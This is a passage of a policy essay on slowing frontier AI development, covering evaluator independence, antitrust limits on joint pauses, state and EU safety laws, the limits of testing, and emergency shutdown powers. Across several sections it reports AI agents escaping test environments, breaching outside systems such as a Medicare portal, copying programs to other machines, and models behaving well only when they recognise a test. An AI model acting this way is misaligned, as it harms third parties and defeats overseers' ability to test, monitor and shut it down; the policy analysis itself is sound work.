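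Even with full access, the evaluators could not stop a training run or a release. They could only warn people who had that power, or resign in public.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that such monitors would not restrain a company. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects AI evaluators without that government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

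Karpf's argument is partly about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators are not independent if they earn similar salaries from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, many will eventually apply for a job there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

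METR's record partly answers this, because METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own progress, which a captured monitor would have had good reason to avoid. Monitors can also help without penalties when companies already want to slow down together. In the payoff table, verification alone halved the trust that each company needed. Karpf's objection is much stronger if a company is tempted to cheat, because an evaluator can expose the breach but cannot make it unprofitable.

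Amodei also narrows the disagreement by asking governments to make the evaluators compulsory. A law could provide the enforcement power that Karpf finds missing, though he would still object to letting the industry shape that law. Legal power alone is not enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, government supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

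Until there is a law, developers could pay into a common fund to hire evaluators, let them publish without the consent of the company they evaluate, and bar them from joining that company for two years. Developers could also deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke a promise to slow down. That would create a real penalty, but it would also make the arrangement look more like an agreement that competition law forbids.

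### Safety standards and limits on output

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons.

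An agreement to complete certain security tests before releasing a model is a safety standard, to which a court would probably apply the rule of reason, while an agreement not to release a model before March limits output. Amodei's pacing plan has elements of both, because a demanding standard can delay a product just as a fixed date can. The table, based largely on Felstead's analysis, includes the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe.

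| Arrangement | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Companies share test methods and incident reports | Rule of reason; low risk if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Usually rule of reason; riskier if the standard shuts out a rival or serves as cover for limiting output |
| Voluntary pausing: each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
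| Mutual auditor: each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement: the companies sign a contract to pause together | High risk that a court finds it illegal per se |
| Pausing requirement: a law makes them all pause | No violation, because they are obeying the law |

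Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a joint pause by the companies more likely to last, but Felstead points out that they also help to prove an agreement between competitors.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. This distinction is imperfect, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

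The first lawsuit came on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would give paying customers less for their money. As evidence, they cite the executives' public exchange on 12 September and the employees' statement from July. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

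The claim looks weak on the public evidence. Several executives praised the same essay, but none publicly promised a specific delay in return for another's. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain private messages that could strengthen their claim. Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused.

### Legal protection for cooperation

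A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it begins a joint project. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. A favourable letter describes only the department's present view and does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead thinks fear of an inconclusive answer may explain why AI companies had not requested a letter by 2025.

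Joint research has firmer protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to contractual research ventures and to organisations that develop standards. Those that notify the government can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The act would probably cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for development pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

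Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect an actual slowdown. It lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. Companies that act within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The procedure has several stages:

1. The president, or an official with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
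2. An official sponsors the agreement and develops it with the companies, while the antitrust agencies monitor the process.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), finds that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement and continues to supervise it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A pause in AI development would be a less familiar use, because the government would be asking companies to produce less. It would also require a president who wanted the pause. Signing the White House Accord did not replace any of these stages.

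### Requests for an exemption

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

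Such suspicion has some basis. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a safety-standards body's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim by a maker of plastic conduit. Leading AI companies could likewise write standards that only they could afford to meet.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. One warned that Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

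The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry on the subject in 2026. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have adopted an exemption or guidance that covers a joint slowdown. Companies can meanwhile share safety research at fairly low legal risk, but agreeing to a binding pause would be legally risky.

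### Article 101 in Europe

An American exemption would not protect the companies in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies normally judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, but they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question.

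In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would reduce pollution. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

A joint AI pause would keep harmful products off the market, as the washing-machine agreement did, but it would also limit technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did. Companies would have a better chance of approval if they held back only models that failed a published safety test, kept competing on everything else, and ended the pause once they had fixed the fault.

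## Rules that let development continue under conditions

Companies that agree among themselves to withhold a model risk an antitrust suit, which they avoid if a law requires them to withhold it. A law also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement. Mitigation requirements are a fairly mild kind of law, because they let development or release continue as long as specified safeguards are in place.

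Most AI laws passed so far are milder still. They require a company to describe its safeguards publicly but largely let the company choose what those safeguards are.

### Seven kinds of requirement

The table describes each requirement in a fairly strict form. Few existing laws go this far.

| Requirement | What the company produces | Who checks it | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A written account of the harms the model could cause, their likelihood and the planned safeguards | A regulator or auditor | A fine for a missing or false assessment; more safeguards if the risk is too high |
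| Testing before internal use or release | Results, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests | Outside testers or a government laboratory | Repairs and a new test before the model is used or released |
| Independent audit | Access to staff, records and models | An auditor the company does not control | A list of faults to correct by a deadline, with a copy to the regulator |
| Security of weights | A security plan and the results of simulated thefts | Security specialists | Tighter limits on who can use the model until the gaps are closed |
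| Tested containment | Proof that agents cannot leave their test environment and that staff can cut them off | Outside testers who try to break the controls | Agents run with fewer tools, or not at all |
| Incident reporting | A prompt notice, then a fuller account | An agency that can compare reports from several companies | A fine for late reporting; an investigation |
| Approval before release | An application containing most of the above | A regulator | The model stays unreleased |

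Under the other six requirements, a company can usually go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. An approval rule requires the company to wait for permission, so a regulator that is overworked or unsure holds the model back instead of, in effect, letting it through.

The requirements also depend on one another. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and a company that barely monitors its agents will find few incidents to report.

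### The laws already passed

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any provider of such a model |
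| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using a model internally. The law rarely sets a minimum standard for them. For example, a developer must describe its use of outside assessors, but a framework that gave them a very small role would still cover the subject.

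By the day of release, the developer publishes a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries can cover models that are never released, such as the prototype that led the July attack on Hugging Face. The office receives only the developer's own summaries, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying tests.

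The firmest duties are to follow the published framework and not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company that counts as large.

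New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these duties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the main differences. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot delay its report until it finishes investigating. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature.

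The legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, and it lowers the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. They must test their models, including by attacking them, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

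Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and normally use independent evaluators. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused. The Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so it may not cover one that stays in the laboratory.

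### California's new auditing laws

In September 2026 California added two laws about those who would check AI companies. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI models for safety risks and recommend changes. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire a verifier or auditor. California's executive order of 18 September asked officials to study whether the largest developers should have to admit verifiers to their offices and have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently checked. To carry out the new laws, the order also requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the first stage of work on the auditor register by 1 December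 2027.

The officials' answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now mostly set their own. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and an outside body would verify their plans for containing a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report also recommends wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

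### The proposals in Congress

The federal government has so far relied mainly on cooperation. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline falls four months before California has to publish its own criteria for verifiers.

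Several proposals would replace this with binding law:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** The version introduced in July sets duties according to a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version.
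- **The SAFE AI Act.** An outline released on 19 November would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it a floor that states could build on. By early December the sponsors had turned it into a discussion draft.
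- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before an advanced model could be released.
- **The Senate negotiators' draft.** It would create a duty of care, under which developers must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

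Hashim and colleagues note that under the first three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations and could block dangerous models. They consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, and write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The Senate draft is harder to assess because negotiators had not published its text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it in September. They were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without new rules, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done. But developers would learn what the duty required only as courts decided cases, many of them after someone had been harmed. The power to block a release would partly address this problem by letting the government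 act before harm occurs.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

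### One model under three systems

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In 200 test runs, testers give its agents ordinary tasks on a sealed copy of a company network. The agents go beyond their task in three runs, and in one of these they copy a working program to a second machine. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentions that it may be in a test. The developer's framework calls for stricter safeguards once a model can spread across outside computers and keep itself running there. The results don't establish whether this model can do so.

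Under SB 53, staff can start using the model at once. The developer includes its assessment in the next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The test results are not a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developer. The conditions for releasing the model depend on how the developer worded its framework. If the framework requires safeguards only after the threshold has clearly been reached, the developer can publish its report and release the model the same day.

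If the framework also applies when the company can't rule out the ability, the company must add the safeguards first. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to a new model without having established that the model needed them. SB 53 would enforce a company's promise to do this, but it doesn't require a company to make one.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Purely internal use in California can still go ahead. Before a European release, the developer has to assess the danger that agents will spread and reduce it. If it has signed the code, it must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and explain why to the AI Office. It doesn't need the office's permission, so a confident developer could release the model.

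The Commission could then run its own evaluation. It can order further safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. One program copied in 200 runs might not be enough to raise such a concern. The Commission could ask for more tests, but Europeans would be using the model in the meantime.

An approval system would stop the release. The developer would have to run better tests, add safeguards or persuade the regulator that the three runs did not matter. But if the law covered only release, staff could keep using the model, perhaps to write its successor's code. All three systems would therefore allow the kind of internal activity that led to the July attack. California's proposal for independent testing throughout development is meant to close this gap.

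Suppose ten models produced results like these and one of them was dangerous. SB 53 could allow all ten to be released, while a strict approval system would hold all ten back. Approval is the better policy if the nine needless delays do less harm than it prevents. The case for it is much stronger if the regulator can settle most cases in weeks than if it takes a year.

### Tests that miss the danger

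A test can miss a rare failure because the testers did not run it often enough. If a model behaves well in all 200 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A developer that then launched 50,000 agents could see 750 of them fail. To bring the limit down to one in 50,000, testers would need about 150,000 runs without a failure.

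Running more tests does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model acts outside its task 5 percent of the time in real use, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in them. Testers would see a failure rate of only 1 percent, however many tests they ran, and the model would pass under a rule that allowed up to 2 percent. More realistic tests and monitoring of real use would both reduce this error, but neither would show how much error remained.

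Testers may also miss an ability that the model has. A model that cannot break into a network alone may succeed with better tools, more computing power or a thousand copies of itself. The July agents did much of their work as a group, so tests of single agents could have missed what the group could do.

Several proposed laws assume that better methods for assessing risk will be ready in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation because its requirements for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist, so the plan is missing its first steps. An approval law would have the same problem, because a regulator that had to decide within 90 days without an accepted test would be relying on its own judgement or the developer's.

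### Who would do the checking

Much of the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on the access they can negotiate. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that licensing private verifiers would attract money and talent to the field. It recommends this over paying a government institute to run the tests, because nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe.

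If developers choose and pay their verifiers, strict verifiers may lose business to lenient ones. A regulator could prevent some of this by assigning verifiers to companies, or by rechecking a sample of the verifiers' work and withdrawing licences from those who do it badly. Demand for verification is also likely to grow faster than supply. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

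Governments are short of specialists too. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

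The same people also move between regulators and the companies they regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a detailed guide to carrying out SB 53. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find an auditor who has no reason to favor a past or future employer.

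### Delay and cost

Amodei forecasts a possible botnet between March and September 2027. California might not publish its criteria for verifiers until two months into that period, and its December deadline for the auditor register falls after it. Europe's rules took longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the provider of a frontier model until August 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

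Legislators could shorten the wait for rules by putting a few simple duties in the law and leaving the rest to a regulator. They could also let temporary standards take effect while the regulator consulted on permanent ones. Temporary standards would contain more mistakes, so they would suit precautions that place little burden on developers better than a ban on release.

Many compliance costs are fixed. If testing, audits and legal work cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion. A strict rule could therefore strengthen the leading companies, even if they had not lobbied for it.

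SB 53 gives developers with less revenue fewer duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Lawmakers could instead apply the same safety duties to every frontier model and help small companies pay for the tests.

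### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

A short reporting deadline might not have applied to the breach, which, like the July attack, did little harm and does not fit California's or New York's definition of a critical safety incident well. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 30 June, California's 15 days would have ended on 15 July, and New York's 72 hours would have ended on 3 July had the RAISE Act been in force.

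Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the victims of an attack. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to European authorities. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

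A duty to warn the victim would have fitted the case better. A law could require a developer that has good reason to believe one of its agents entered an outside system without permission to warn the system's owner within 72 hours. The owner could then fix the security gap and find out whose records the agent had seen. The developer would also send a copy of the warning to the regulator, which could look for a pattern across companies. Because the rule would not depend on the amount of damage, it would also cover near misses.

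A reporting deadline does not help until the developer knows about the breach. California's order refers to agents hacking other companies "in some instances undetected for months". A reporting rule must therefore also require developers to keep records of what agents do on outside networks and to search those records promptly.

### Disclosure or government standards

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out and Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the technical knowledge, and publish the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Like the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, this approach produces evidence for better standards later. It also imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small.

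So far California has done much less of the verification. It requires no independent audit of frontier models, and its Office of Emergency Services mostly receives summaries. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to write their own safety rules. The developers' frameworks give this argument some support, because each company can loosen the rules it wrote.

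Some of the industry partly agrees. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, the first three of which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. His support makes such a law more likely to pass, but it is also a reason to check whether the details would favour companies that already do these things.

The lack of reliable tests is a good argument against a law that sets a precise limit on how dangerous a model may be, but a much weaker one against standards for security and containment, where engineers already know many of the right precautions. A law could require outside testers to try to escape from a training environment before each large run and after any major change to the network. Competent testers would have had a reasonable chance of finding the gap that OpenAI's agent escaped through in September, without having to judge how dangerous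 the model was.

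## Government orders to suspend or shut down a model

Audits and licences are meant to prevent trouble. If agents were already spreading across other people's computers, a government would need an emergency order against a specific model to stop them within hours. No US law clearly lets federal officials give an American company such an order about a model it runs in the United States. But they have several broad powers, and in June 2026 they used export controls in a way that took two models offline for everyone.

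### Existing powers in the United States

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech did not change the law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

A presidential declaration of emergency would not by itself stop a model, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to name the other laws whose emergency powers he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but usually only with enough votes to override a veto.

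| Law | What it permits | Whether it reaches a US company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency and activates powers in other laws | Not by itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | After a declaration, the president can block dealings in property with a foreign link | Only if the threat and the property both have the foreign link |
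| Defense Production Act | The president can put defence orders first, allocate resources and collect information | Doubtful for a shutdown; yes for information |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals | Indirectly, through foreign users and staff |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close radio stations in an emergency, and wire facilities in a war or threat of war | It might cut the model's connections, but only in the second case |

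IEEPA comes closest in its wording, since it lets the president prohibit the "use" of property. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. A swarm that an American company trained and ran in Texas would not obviously meet either condition. Officials could argue that foreign shareholders have an interest in the model, but the threat would still be domestic. The act also exempts "information or informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

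In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this did not include a power to tax. The statute's text better supports a ban on using a model. However, three of the six justices also reasoned that Congress would have spoken clearly before giving the president a power of such economic importance. A president who used a sanctions law to shut down a leading American product would face the same argument. IEEPA is better suited to dealing with a foreign group that has a model's stolen weights. The president could freeze the group's assets and forbid American cloud companies to deal with it.

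The Defense Production Act is mainly a law for getting things made. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its model on the department's terms, the opposite of shutting a model down. Officials could try to allocate all of a data centre's chips to defensive work, leaving none for the dangerous model, but a court might well treat that as an indirect shutdown order. The act is more useful for collecting evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

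Section 706 predates the internet, but a data centre's cables might still count as a facility for wire communication. The president could close them only during a war or the threat of one. Closing them would disconnect every other customer in the building, and the model could keep running inside.

The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. In June, the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department lifted the controls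 later that month.

The shutdown was therefore a side effect of the controls. A company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the controls would not have stopped agents that only American staff were using. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, objects that the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. It wants Congress to fix this with legislation, but takes no position on whether the government's decision was wise.

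### Powers in Europe and Britain

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers specific to AI models. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses can face the Act's highest fine for such models.

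Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, it also needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can ask for the milder step of reducing risk. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and can make any promises the company offers binding. This process suits a dispute that lasts weeks, but Article 93 has no accelerated procedure for a swarm that is spreading overnight.

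Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is faster and much broader. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The event must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications, health services and the supply of money, so a large botnet could qualify even if it injured nobody.

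The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including prohibiting an activity or confiscating property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could use it to stop a model running in a British data centre, but if the model ran on American servers, they could only block British users from accessing it.

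### The proposed powers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. On the same day, other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains a separate emergency power. The table compares four proposed powers, none of which is law: those in the two bills, the one in the SAFE AI outline, and the one that California's officials recommended in November.

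| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI outline, as announced | California, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A "serious and immediate danger" | An "emergency" |
| Decision-maker | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary of commerce | The secretary of commerce, in the later draft | The state, with no official named |
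| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not stated | Not stated |
| Review | The secretary reconsiders on request; a federal appeals court can review | A hearing inside the department, then federal court | "Due process", without details | Not stated |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | Civil penalties, without amounts | Not stated |

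Under the Kill Switch Act, any of four events outside a structured test is a covered incident:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the developer or operator loses control of a model

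Loss of control includes a model's pursuit of any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition covers an agent that cheats on a routine coding task. In such a case, the developer's main protection would be the rule that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. The agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack took place during structured testing and so fell outside the bill. The government could have answered that breaking into another company is no longer part of a test. Congress could settle the question by making the bill cover anything a model does outside its test environment.

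The bill has other gaps. It applies only to companies that sell access to such models and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a laboratory that kept its only model to itself would be exempt. The actions it lists include stopping inference, which means running a trained model, but not stopping training. An order to stop inference could still halt reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to attempt its tasks, but pretraining could continue.

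The penalty may also be too small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from the suspended model, paying $20 million a day could be cheaper than obeying. But the secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and few boards would openly defy a court. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms of up to 10 years for wilful violations would deter executives more directly than a fine that the company pays.

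The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require an incident, so it could in principle cover a risk that is judged to exist but has not been demonstrated. It uses most of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, including the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Amodei's botnet could meet that threshold without hurting anyone because the bill counts intangible property, though lost sales might not count.

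The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". As in the older safety laws, "imminent" describes the risk, so a foreseeable risk that exists today might be enough even if the harm were a year away. On that reading, an official could suspend almost any model that posed a material risk. A court might require more than a present risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

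The SAFE AI Act and California's proposal leave more to officials' judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. An official would have to decide that during the crisis. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary's power to halt models under the SAFE AI discussion draft would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. For over a year, the government could therefore halt a model without having most of the new tools for assessing whether a halt was justified.

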